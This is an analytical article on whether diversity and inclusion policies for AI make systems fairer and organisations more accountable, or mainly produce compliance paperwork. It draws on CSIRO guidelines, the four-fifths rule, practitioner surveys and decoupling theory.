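# Do organisations' diversity and inclusion policies make AI fairer and more accountable, or mainly document compliance?

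## What a diversity policy for AI contains and how it is meant to work

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applicants, banks to score borrowers, and hospitals to support diagnoses. These systems can serve some groups worse than others, and in response many organisations that build or use them have adopted diversity and inclusion policies. A diversity policy for AI ("diversity policy" for short) is an organisation's written rules, roles and procedures for diversity and inclusion in the people, data, process, systems and governance of its AI work. A company's policy might include a hiring target for engineering teams, a requirement to test each model on different groups, and a named executive who approves releases.

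Supporters expect diversity and inclusion policies to make AI fairer and organisations more accountable. Sceptics suspect they mostly produce documents for regulators, clients and the public. Settling the matter requires distinguishing whether a policy exists, whether staff follow it, and whether following it changes how an AI system treats people.

### Diversity, inclusion, fairness and accountability

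*Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (Zowghi and da Rimini, 2023), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, defines both terms specifically for AI. Diversity is the representation of differences in human attributes, including race, sex, language, religion, age, disability, neurodiversity and combinations of these, within a group or society. Inclusion means proactively involving people with these attributes who affect an AI system or are affected by it. A company can measure diversity by counting people, but inclusion depends on what those people get to do, so an engineering team with as many women as men may still lack inclusion if a few of the men make every design decision.

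Diversity and inclusion describe how an organisation builds a system. Fairness describes how the system's benefits, errors and decisions are distributed across groups of people, as measured by a stated metric. A system can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of each are qualified, and a screening tool passes 50 of each. The selection rates are equal. But if 45 of the men who pass are qualified and only 30 of the women are, the tool has rejected 10% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women.

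Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a system's results, can be made to correct them, and faces consequences for failing to. It can exist without fairness. For example, a bank's head of credit might answer for a loan-scoring model that wrongly turns down more applicants from one ethnic group. She explains the problem to the board, orders a retraining when the regulator objects, and loses her bonus when the gap persists. Many companies will have less accountability than this, perhaps only a named owner on a form. A model can also be fair without anyone being accountable for it, if its error rates happen to be equal across groups at a firm where nobody checks them and nobody would have to act if they diverged.

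### The five parts of the CSIRO model

Zowghi and da Rimini divide what they call the AI ecosystem into five parts (humans, data, process, system and governance) and add the environment where the system will operate, such as a hospital or a recruitment firm. They attach numbered guidelines to each part, and CSIRO (2023) has published a version online. The clauses below paraphrase that guidance in the form a company might adopt.

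| Part | What it covers | Example of a policy clause |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | The people who build, use and live with the system | Recruit data science teams as diverse as the population the system will affect |
| Data | What the system learns from, and who collects and labels it | Use training data that match the demographics of the people affected |
| Process | The work from choosing a problem to monitoring the product | Appoint a board that answers for algorithmic bias |
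| System | The product in its setting | Give stakeholders a part in the final review and sign-off |
| Governance | The structures that hold the work to laws, standards and policy | State how staff will map and measure the risk of bias, and by what standard |

Some of these clauses are easier for an outsider to check than others. Whether a company has a bias board is a simple matter of fact. The hiring clause can only be a general aim, because a team of eight engineers cannot mirror the population of a country. Zowghi and da Rimini also warn against expecting diverse team members to stand in for the communities a system affects. Their sign-off clause does not specify what happens when stakeholders refuse to sign. The governance clause, from CSIRO's online guidance, lets the organisation choose the standard, so a company could pick one that its models already meet.

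Zowghi and da Rimini drew the guidelines from literature reviews, reports and informal conversations with specialists. That makes them a considered list of what ought to help, but not evidence that it does. Zowghi and da Rimini also leave AI fairness out of their scope as a separate, well-documented topic, though several of their guidelines call for fairness analysis. A company could therefore adopt the whole set without committing itself to any particular level of fairness.

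In a later CSIRO project, *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025) turned the guidelines into 253 assessment questions under the same five headings. They started from 46 guidelines, wrote some questions by hand and generated others with the language model GPT-4o, then merged and pruned the list over eight versions. They evaluated it with 70 AI-generated personas representing different AI jobs. This simulation can suggest whether the questions look relevant to a data scientist or a product manager, but it cannot show whether answering them all leads a team to build a better system. A sceptic might therefore say that a completed questionnaire mainly documents compliance.

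### From a written rule to a different result

A written rule affects a loan applicant only if it first changes what people in the organisation do. The expected sequence looks like this:

**policy → who builds the system, what they test, who can stop a release → results for the people affected**

For a hiring clause to make an AI system fairer, it has to change whom the company recruits, and the new recruits have to join the team that builds the system. They must then notice a problem their colleagues would have missed, or ask for a test nobody else had thought of, and their colleagues have to listen. Each of these steps can fail while the company's diversity statistics improve.

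Testing is more direct, because a clause can require staff to compare results between groups. This comparison needs demographic data, so CSIRO advises organisations to collect details such as age and gender identity from users. Zowghi and da Rimini acknowledge, though, that some people will not want to disclose their sexuality or religion. As a result, a company may have good tests for men and women but none for smaller or more vulnerable groups.

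Someone also needs the authority to act. If a test finds a gap two days before launch, a person or board must be able to delay the launch, pay for a repair, or cancel the product. Zowghi and da Rimini found in the literature that AI projects often leave responsibility for diversity and inclusion unclear, both overall and for specific objectives at each stage. The other two changes depend on this authority, because without it a test only produces a report and a diverse team can only try to persuade others. A bias board also needs tests, since it cannot act on a gap that nobody has measured.

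Even a repaired model can go wrong in use. Zowghi and da Rimini give the example of a medical system trained in large city hospitals that may not work as intended in small rural ones, where staff training and the quality of clinical records differ. They add that an algorithm can satisfy a fairness criterion and still have harmful effects once people act on its output. Recruiters might, for instance, follow its advice for some candidates and overrule it for others. Fairness therefore has to be judged by the final decisions about people, which a pre-release score can only predict.

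### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

The impact ratio is a simple measure of group differences in hiring. It divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose an employer's software screens 100 men and 100 women, and selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 50/100 = 0.5 and 40/100 = 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

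That figure is exactly at the threshold in a well-known American guideline. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and a rate above four-fifths generally does not. The text does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8, but the agencies gave an example in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) in which a ratio of exactly 80% does not indicate adverse impact. If the software had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

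The agencies called this a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", and meant it to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. They had good statistical reasons, because the ratio doesn't take account of how many people were assessed. If the software favoured neither sex, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in our example about 15 times in 100. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same two rates, the ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000.

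Two cases in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a reprint of the same answers, show that the rule can mislead in either direction. In one, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 75%, below the 80% threshold, but the agencies would not assume adverse impact on those numbers alone, because Black applicants would have had the higher rate if the employer had hired one more of them in place of a white applicant. In the other, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%, which is above the threshold. But the agencies would treat the ban as having an adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the figures come from a large national sample.

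The ratio also does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can defend a procedure that has an unequal effect by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can reply that an equally effective alternative would do less harm. In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, the EEOC warned that it might not accept passing the four-fifths test as proof that a procedure was lawful. It suggested that employers ask software vendors whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard such as statistical significance, which courts often use.

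The guideline's official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so press employers into race-based decisions. The guidelines were still in effect then. In July the Office of Personnel Management announced that it was removing them from federal hiring regulations. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

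The law firm note Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that employers can still face claims over unequal effects because the June opinion does not have the force of law. The ratio can still be calculated and used whatever happens to the federal threshold, and New York City's audit law for hiring software relies on it.

### Two ways for one rule to fail

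Researchers who study organisations use "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation adopts and what follows from it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, describe this as the "classic" notion. In means-end decoupling, an organisation carries out the policy but does not achieve its purpose.

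A company might publish the rule "test every model for group differences", release ten models in a year, and test only three because of deadlines or missing demographic data. This is called policy-practice decoupling, and an inspector could find it by comparing the list of releases with the list of test reports.

Suppose the staff do test all ten. They might compare men with women but never look at age or disability, use records of past applicants who differ from the people now applying, or find a large gap, file the result and release the model anyway. In each case the company has fully complied with its rule, but the people the model disadvantages are no better off. This is means-end decoupling, and the inspector with two lists would not detect it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling (2024)* similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility needs to move from whether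 companies carry out their activities to how those activities affect society and the environment.

### Evidence that a policy does more than record compliance

Integrated governance means rules that trigger tests during development, can block a release and continue to apply after deployment. A compliance artefact is a policy, report or role whose main effect is to show that an organisation has met a requirement. Both can produce the same paperwork, so the difference lies in how the paperwork is used. CSIRO, for example, recommends that organisations deploying a system use the developer's documented specifications to test for bias in their own setting. A specification has a practical function if a hospital uses it for this testing, but is a compliance artefact if nobody consults it after the audit.

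The dates of tests and the decisions of bias boards are more informative. Test results could have influenced a release meeting only if staff produced them beforehand. Records of launches that a bias board delayed, changed or cancelled would show that it has real authority, particularly if it overruled a product manager. If the board has blocked no launches, it may be powerless, or developers may have fixed problems early because they knew a test was coming, in which case the fixes should appear in earlier versions of the model.

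To establish that people fared better under the policy, an investigator needs the same fairness metric, measured on decisions about real people, from before and after the policy took effect. Blocked launches are not enough evidence. The investigator also needs a comparison group, since models can improve for unrelated reasons such as better training data. A company could introduce mandatory group testing in half of its product teams in January and in the other half in July, preferably assigning teams to dates at random, and compare the two halves over the months in between.

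## What AI practitioners say about these policies

Such comparisons are rare. Researchers have more often asked the people who build AI systems what their employers do and whether it helps. The survey closest to this subject comes from the CSIRO group behind the diversity guidelines. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025) surveyed 61 practitioners and found strong support for diversity and inclusion but inconsistent practice. They also worried that governance structures might "simply exist for regulatory compliance purposes".

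The survey's finding that practice is patchy is believable, and larger surveys suggest the same. The concern that policies mainly document compliance goes beyond what the survey measured, and several of the figures used to support it conflict with the paper's own results.

### Who answered

Malik and colleagues ran the survey as an anonymous online form from October to December 2024, after a trial with four practitioners. They sent invitations through industry networks, professional associations, internal mailing lists, LinkedIn and other social media. They acknowledge that voluntary participation may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject or strong opinions about it.

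Of the 61 respondents, 77% worked in development, 36% in management and 16% in governance; some had more than one role. Thirty-nine per cent worked in organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 38% in organisations with 50 or fewer. About two thirds were men, 70% identified as Asian, and just over half had one to five years' experience in AI. Eighty per cent had worked with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

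The questionnaire had no question about country, so nobody can tell which respondents worked under laws that require such policies. This makes a claim about regulatory compliance harder to support. The 61 anonymous respondents may also represent fewer than 61 organisations, because several colleagues at one company could have described the same policy.

### What they believed and what they reported

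The questions followed the five parts of the CSIRO model. The table shows the main answers as percentages of all respondents. It combines process and system because one question about benefits covered both.

| Part | Belief | Reported practice | Most common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Diverse teams reduce bias: 67% | Active recruitment: 51% | Under-representation in AI teams: 38% |
| Data | Diverse data reduce bias: 87% | Collecting from many demographic groups: 54%; bias audits of datasets: 41% | Missing or inaccurate demographic data: 49% |
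| Process and system | Diversity practices make AI decisions fairer: 44% | Attention to diversity before and during development: 59%; afterwards: 41% | Recognising unconscious bias in systems: 57% |
| Governance | Policies improve accountability and transparency: 45% | Partial or informal policies: 51%; full policies: 18% | Unclear guidelines: 54% |

Malik and colleagues interpret the gap between belief and practice as a failure of implementation. Their main example is that 87% think diverse data reduce bias, while only 41% say their organisation audits its datasets. But a team could diversify its data by collecting from a wider population without ever running an audit, so some of this gap comes from comparing a general belief with one particular method.

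Many respondents also did not know what their employer did about diversity and inclusion. Some 23% were unsure about its efforts on team diversity, 20% about its governance policies, and 30% about how it evaluated systems for inclusiveness. Early-career staff made up three quarters of those unsure about team diversity, compared with about half of the whole sample. The 41% therefore includes only people who knew of dataset audits, and more of their organisations may run them. The uncertainty also matters because developers can hardly follow a policy if they do not know whether it exists.

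The fall in attention to diversity, from 59% during development to 41% afterwards, amounts to 11 people, and answers to another question make it harder to interpret. When asked how their organisations evaluated systems for inclusiveness, 51% of respondents chose ongoing monitoring, which the questionnaire illustrated with tracking performance across demographic groups. The questionnaire also listed monitoring as an example of post-development work, so at least six people must have reported monitoring in one answer and left out the post-development stage in the other. Attention may well fade after release, but this survey gives only a rough idea of how much.

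### The argument that policies mainly serve compliance

Malik and colleagues contrast the 45% of respondents who believe governance structures improve accountability and transparency with the 18% of managers who see a direct effect on AI fairness. They take organisations' prioritising of data anonymisation (62%) over bias audits (41%) and algorithmic fairness testing (15%) as a sign of a compliance-driven approach. Because attention to diversity also declines after development, they question whether governance structures are really part of how organisations build AI.

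The survey did not ask organisations why they adopted their policies, so it cannot confirm the reasonable suspicion that the policies mainly document compliance. A company that cared only about satisfying a regulator might write a policy, protect personal data because privacy law is strict, and lose interest after launch. But a well-meaning company with too little money or expertise could give the same answers.

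The survey question that came closest to testing whether these policies mainly document compliance asked which ethical standards had inspired the policy. Its options included the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI and Microsoft's diversity strategy, but no statute, so respondents whose employers had written their policies to comply with a law had no suitable option. Another question listed possible benefits of diversity practices, and 44% chose fairer decisions while 35% chose compliance with ethical and legal standards, which gives little support to the theory that the policies are mainly about compliance.

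The paper also suggests that many organisations treat governance as a compliance necessity, because only 28% saw it as a competitive advantage. That does not follow, since a hospital could adopt a policy to protect its patients without expecting it to win business from other hospitals.

### Checking the figures

The 18% figure for managers is the most striking number in the argument but also the least reliable. Managers made up 36% of the sample, or about 22 people, so 18% of them is four. If one more manager had agreed, the figure would have been 23%. The 22 were not a random sample of all AI managers, and even if they had been, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 7% to 39%. The 18% also can't be compared directly with the 45% of all respondents, because the two figures cover different groups and different statements.

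It is unclear where the four managers expressed this view. Question 25, the only one about the effects of governance, concerns the "success and sustainability" of diversity initiatives. Respondents could say that policies help apply diversity principles more consistently, strengthen accountability and transparency, sustain the initiatives, improve commitment to ethical practice, or give the organisation a competitive edge. They could also answer that policies have little or no impact on the initiatives. None of the options concerns the fairness of AI systems, so a manager who left every box empty would not have been denying an effect on fairness.

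The 45% calls for similar caution because the option combines accountability with transparency and defines neither. People who chose it may have been thinking of a published report rather than an executive who bears consequences when a system fails.

In the results section, 39% of respondents report algorithmic bias testing, which the questionnaire describes as using fairness metrics or comparing performance between subgroups. The 15% figure given for algorithmic fairness testing is wrong. It refers to counterfactual or perturbation testing, a more specialised technique in which a tester might change an applicant's sex from male to female, leave everything else the same, and check whether the model's score changes.

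The claim that organisations put privacy ahead of fairness looks doubtful too. The most common bias measure in the survey, at 67%, was adjusting the data before training, for example by rebalancing or reweighting groups. This was slightly more common than anonymisation, but the discussion leaves it out of the comparison. Anonymisation can also hinder fairness tests when it removes the details needed to compare groups, so it was an odd answer to a question about making datasets diverse.

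The figures on how many organisations have policies are also inconsistent. The discussion gives the share with some structured policy as 55%, but in the results 51% of respondents report partial policies and 18% full ones, a total of 69%. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so that total may count some people twice. The percentages for all the options add up to 104%, or about 63 answers from 61 people. If everyone answered, at most two people could have chosen both "partial" and "full", so the true share is at least 66%.

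According to the discussion section, 70% of respondents from small companies reported having no policy. That would be 16 of the 23 respondents from companies with up to 50 employees. But only eight people in the whole sample (13%) said they had no policy. Even if all eight worked at small companies, they would make up only 35% of that group.

Several other statements in the discussion have similar problems.

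| In the discussion | In the results or questionnaire |
|---|---|
| 18% are unsure how data affect diversity and inclusion in AI | 5% are unsure; another 13% see little or no effect |
| 41% believe dataset audits can ensure diversity and inclusion | 41% report that their organisation carries out such audits |
| 26% of women cite barriers to career progression, against 70% of men | Women held 26% of management roles and men 70%; no question covered respondents' own careers |
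| 45% say governance improves accountability and transparency | 27 people out of 61 would be 44%, and 28 would be 46% |

The last discrepancy could be harmless, since 27 out of 60 would be exactly 45% if one person skipped the question. The others, and the 15% in the compliance argument, look like errors in copying figures from the results to the discussion. The results section is the better guide to what people answered.

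The paper, dated 24 May 2025, appears to have no corrected or journal version. In August 2026, two of its authors published *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (Bano and Zowghi, 2026), which recommends that organisations make someone accountable for reviewing risks and responding to incidents, and that they monitor systems once they are live. It does not cite the survey in support.

The results section does not include a more useful comparison, between the eleven respondents who reported fully implemented policies and the eight who reported none. If the eleven had also reported much more testing and monitoring, that would have been a first hint that policies affect daily work, though groups this small could not have settled the question.

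### The obstacles people named

The answers about obstacles are more reliable, because people who work with a policy are well placed to know what gets in its way, and the discussion does not depend on reinterpreting what they said. On governance, 54% named a lack of clear guidelines, 41% uneven enforcement across teams, 33% difficulty measuring the impact of policies, 30% difficulty fitting policies to their organisation's existing goals, and 25% accountability and transparency. Only 13% chose resistance from stakeholders who see diversity work as unnecessary or burdensome.

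The uneven enforcement that practitioners describe is policy-practice decoupling, in which a rule exists but some teams ignore it. Difficulty in measuring impact is more troubling for anyone assessing whether policies work, because an organisation that cannot measure a policy's effects may follow it faithfully for years without noticing that it has none.

Practitioners make this complaint about guidelines even though many exist, including CSIRO's own. They may not know about them, or may find them too general to use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. Of the 161 studies of practitioners it reviewed, more than 100 reported that policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract for real development work.

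These percentages show how often people chose each obstacle from a fixed list, not how serious it was. Resistance might affect few organisations but stop a policy completely in those few.

### Larger surveys

Most larger surveys cover "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability, so their findings apply only partly to diversity policies. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), a global survey of organisations, usefully separates policies from daily work by distinguishing organisational maturity (processes, frameworks and culture) from operational maturity (the safeguards in place for particular systems). A company with an ethics committee but no bias tests would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

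Australia has the most detailed recent figures. For the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), the research firm Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people with significant influence over AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees. It recruited them from an online business panel in April and May 2025, and the government's National AI Centre sponsored the work. Respondents said which of 45 responsible AI practices their organisation had implemented or planned, and Fifth Quadrant sorted the organisations into four groups by their score.

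| Group | Share of sample | Have AI standards or guidelines | Average practices in place, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 17% | 81% | 4–5 |
| Developing | 48% | 96% | 11–12 |
| Implementing | 23% | 97% | 18–19 |
| Leading | 12% | 100% | 32–33 |

Across all groups, about 94% of organisations had standards or guidelines, but on average they had put only 14 or 15 of the 45 practices in place. Nearly all of the Developing group and all of the Leading group had standards, yet the Leading group had almost three times as many practices in place. An outsider can therefore learn very little about what an organisation does from whether it has a document.

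The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024, although Fifth Quadrant had changed the list of practices somewhat. The score is generous because planned practices count for half as much as implemented ones.

Documentation was the most common practice in all three of the more mature groups, tied in the Leading group with having a risk or governance committee (both 90%). This fits the view that the policies mainly document compliance, but documentation does not necessarily come at the expense of testing. In the Implementing group, 59% had reviewed their training data and algorithms for bias, nearly as many as the 64% that kept full records of development.

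Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports a second set of figures, from nearly 250 organisations that assessed themselves with an online version of the index. Of these, 45% have an AI risk or governance committee, but only 32% review their training data and algorithms for bias. Only 20% have robust processes to detect unintended consequences, emerging risks and model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) once a system is live, and 21% offer members of the public a way to seek redress when a system harms them. Fairness scored lowest of the index's five areas, at 7 out of 20, while the others scored 9 or 10.

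This supports Malik and colleagues' finding that checks after release are weak, with a much larger sample. It does not show that the committees exist for appearances. An organisation that means to have both a committee and monitoring will usually have the committee first, because a committee is cheap and quick to set up, while monitoring a live system takes engineers, data and money. In the panel survey, 16% of organisations were still introducing AI and had little to monitor. Among those that assessed themselves, 34% planned to start monitoring for drift. Whether they carry out these plans will be better evidence of their motives than the current gap between committees and monitoring.

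The self-assessments also deserve some caution because organisations chose to take part, and Fifth Quadrant, which sells help with responsible AI, has an interest in finding a gap. It regards the average of 44 as a fair national figure because the panel survey produced 43. But the two samples differ despite their similar averages. Among the self-assessed organisations, 31% fell into the lowest group and 21% into the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the panel.

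Fifth Quadrant also concludes that organisations do not overstate their progress, since they rate their own ability at 5.9 out of 10. But that is equivalent to 59 out of 100, and they score 44. The company's press release about the panel survey, *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025), instead warned that many organisations overestimate their abilities, since 58% were confident about human oversight but only 23% had fully implemented it. The evidence seems to fit the press release better.

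Answers differ greatly depending on who is asked. The 94% figure comes from people who shape their organisation's AI strategy. Malik and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the software company Workday in which four in five employees said their employer had not yet shared guidelines on responsible AI. The surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, managers may count a policy as implemented when it has never reached the staff who are supposed to follow it.

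*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of AI professionals run between November 2023 and March 2024 by groups representing women, Black, Latin American and queer researchers, among others. The 796 people who completed it rated whether their employer says it values diversity and, separately, whether it shows a visible commitment to it. They rated their employers significantly less favourably on visible commitment.

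Each person answered both questions about one employer, so differences between respondents cannot explain the result. But the sample was unusual. About 60% of respondents were women, compared with about 22% of the AI workforce, and more than half worked in academia. The questions were about workplaces, not AI systems, so the finding is about how employers treat their staff.

The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest, covering 161 studies that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Studies from 2023 onwards describe established fairness tests, internal policies and specialised jobs more often than earlier ones do, which is evidence of some change. But more than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.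 One of them, a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that organisations still struggled to put published guidelines into practice.

If 120 of 161 studies mention low priority, that does not mean three quarters of companies have the problem, especially since researchers have often asked practitioners about their difficulties. Most of the studies also concern predictive or traditional machine learning, with no specific focus on generative AI, and few include participants from Asia.

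Malik and colleagues finished collecting answers in December 2024. They report that governments and technology companies cut back diversity programmes between late 2024 and 2025, so some of the policies their respondents described may since have changed or disappeared.

### How far perceptions can go

Staff can report reliably on what they have seen, such as whether they have read a policy, whether their team ran a test, or whether a deadline cut it short. Their answers are most convincing when they reflect badly on their employer. A strategy chief has little reason to falsely admit that nobody monitors the company's live systems, but may claim thorough monitoring because it sounds respectable. The low figures for checks after release are therefore more trustworthy than the high figures for committees and strategies.

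Practitioners cannot tell whether these policies affect fairness without measuring the effects. A developer who believes that diverse teams reduce bias may have compared the results of several teams, or may just find the idea plausible, and the survey recorded both as the same answer. The answers of the roughly 18 managers who did not report a direct effect on fairness are therefore no better evidence than those of the 41 respondents who believed that diverse teams reduce bias.

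People who test AI systems for fairness can still misinterpret the results. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who did not understand the differences between fairness metrics, and others who applied every metric in a software toolkit without knowing which was appropriate. A team can therefore truthfully say it tests for fairness even if none of its members can interpret the results.

Surveys would be more useful if they asked when a team last delayed a release because of a difference between groups, what the difference was, and whether the delay reduced it. Researchers could then compare the answers with release records. Experiments would be more useful still, but only two of the 161 studies in the review were controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys.

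For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation from April to November 2023. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was that staff felt disconnected from these tools and resisted using them. A questionnaire that asked only whether the organisation had a checklist would have missed this, since the answer would probably have been yes.

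It is often hard to check staff's answers against a system's own records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine learning systems in production, finds that ordinary software logs rarely capture information relevant to responsible AI. For example, an organisation may not have kept the data needed to check whether a live system treated two groups differently last year.

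## How a policy turns into paperwork

The surveys found that many organisations have a written policy but few of the practices it calls for, and they do not explain why. One possible explanation comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that these structures may have little connection with daily work. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, applies their argument to AI, where companies face strong pressure to look responsible to regulators, investors, clients and the public.

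### Why an unused rule can be worth having

Suppose a bank is considering buying software for screening job applications. In a questionnaire, it asks the company selling the software whether it has a policy on diversity and bias. The company may lose the sale without one, so it writes one. The bank asked only whether the policy exists, which its purchasing staff can confirm in a minute.

The questionnaire does not specify which groups the vendor should compare, which metric to use, or how large a gap is acceptable. Firms facing vague requirements tend to copy their peers, which organisational researchers call mimetic isomorphism. The vendor adapts a larger competitor's policy and promises to test for bias "where appropriate".

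The bank also meets only the candidates the software passed, so it never learns how many good ones the software rejected. Rejected candidates do not know how anyone else scored. If the vendor skips its tests, nobody outside the vendor will notice for a long time.

Drafting the policy also costs far less than running the tests it promises. The vendor ticks the same box on the questionnaire whether or not it runs them, so the sale gives it no reason to pay for them.

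This can happen without bad faith, since the managers may fully intend to start testing next quarter. But it depends on the bank accepting a document as enough. If the bank ran the software on its own past applicants, or demanded error rates for named groups, the policy would be much less useful as a substitute for testing.

### How employers reshaped civil rights law

The best-known precedent comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without specifying how employers should comply, and employers filled the gap with policies, grievance procedures and, from the 1980s, diversity programmes. *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics* (Chi, Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) summarises the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on what followed. In her account, firms adopt structures that symbolise attention to the law, the structures become equated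 with responsible conduct, and in time regulators and courts may accept their mere existence as evidence of legality. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that the law regulates help shape what it means.

The content of the duty also changed. Edelman and two colleagues found in 2001 that management writers had broadened the definition of diversity beyond the legally protected categories to include thought, lifestyle, culture, dress and geography. An employer could then call its workforce diverse because its staff came from many regions, regardless of how many Black workers it had hired.

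Scholars disagree about employers' motives. Plitmann (2022), in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, contrasts two accounts and adds a third. Edelman argues that diversity programmes are often "window dressing" that protects employers from liability. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev reply that employers could not have chosen ineffective programmes on purpose, because they did not know which ones worked. Plitmann blames the legal idea of diversity. In the *Bakke* case of 1978, the US Supreme Court's controlling opinion allowed universities to consider race to achieve a varied student body and a lively exchange of ideas, but not to remedy discrimination in society at large. An employer could sincerely pursue and achieve diversity in this sense without reducing racial inequality.

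Dobbin and Kalev's reply does not fully answer Edelman. An employer that wants legal cover doesn't need to know which programmes fail. It only has to pick a cheap one that courts respect and never check whether it works. The three accounts also imply different remedies. Penalties might change a cynical firm's behaviour, and better evidence might help an ignorant one, but neither would do much for a firm that faithfully follows a standard with the wrong aim.

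Procedures seemed to matter when somebody checked them. Plitmann reports that oversight of federal contractors had positive results in the years when the Department of Labor reviewed their compliance. The gains shrank once enforcement weakened under the Reagan administration.

### Decoupling in responsible AI

Horneber (2025) applies this theory to AI in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*. After reviewing earlier research, Horneber concluded that both policy-practice and means-end decoupling can explain why so many organisations struggle to implement responsible AI.

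According to the review, AI practitioners also have a large influence on the outcome. Some act as "institutional entrepreneurs", who try to change how their organisation works, and others as "custodians" of existing practices. An entrepreneur might be a data scientist who persuades her team to add a subgroup test to every release, and a custodian might be a colleague who defends the old release process, perhaps for good reasons of cost or reliability. One team could therefore follow a policy that another ignores, which would fit the uneven enforcement that Malik and colleagues' respondents described.

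A review that interprets the literature through one theory can show that the theory fits, but it is less able to rule out simpler explanations, such as a shortage of money or staff. There is good evidence, however, that firms differ. *Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, found responsible AI practices scattered across companies, with only a small minority going far in implementing them.

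### What three technology companies wrote about diversity

Chi and colleagues examined how a stretching of diversity similar to the one Edelman described might be happening in AI. They collected public documents on AI ethics from Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, companies whose tools many other firms build on. They took the first page of Google results for relevant search terms, followed links from there, and kept the 46 documents that mentioned diversity, equity, inclusion or related legal ideas. These included statements of principle, blog posts, training modules and software manuals. They excluded Amazon because it had published too little.

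In these documents, "diversity" often refers to datasets, use cases and test cohorts, or to the people who label the data. Chi and colleagues accept that AI needs this kind of diversity. A speech recogniser trained on one accent will fail speakers of another, however varied its engineers are. But they point out that a firm can make its datasets more diverse without changing its workforce or the conditions that skewed the data in the first place.

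The term "equity" mostly disappears, and "fairness" appears where a reader might expect it. Chi and colleagues use "equity" to mean the absence of systemic disparities between groups, whereas fairness can also mean treating everyone by the same procedure. A lender that demands five years of local credit history from every applicant is procedurally fair but will turn away most recent immigrants. One Google tutorial has five experts argue over which definition of fairness is best and concludes that there is no right answer. That conclusion is mathematically defensible, but it gives a company no reason to choose a definition that would put it at a disadvantage.

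Some substitutions had sound technical reasons. In its guidance for the Fairness Indicators tool, Google advised against building a classifier for race, which can't be determined from a photograph, and suggested skin tone instead. Skin tone is the right variable for a camera that fails on dark skin, but it would be of little use for a loan model that disadvantages Black applicants through their postcodes. In its guidelines for Personalizer, a service that adapts an app to each user, Microsoft encouraged engineers to question whether they needed demographic information when they had data on behaviour. A team that follows this advice protects privacy, but may later be unable to check whether the service works worse for older users.

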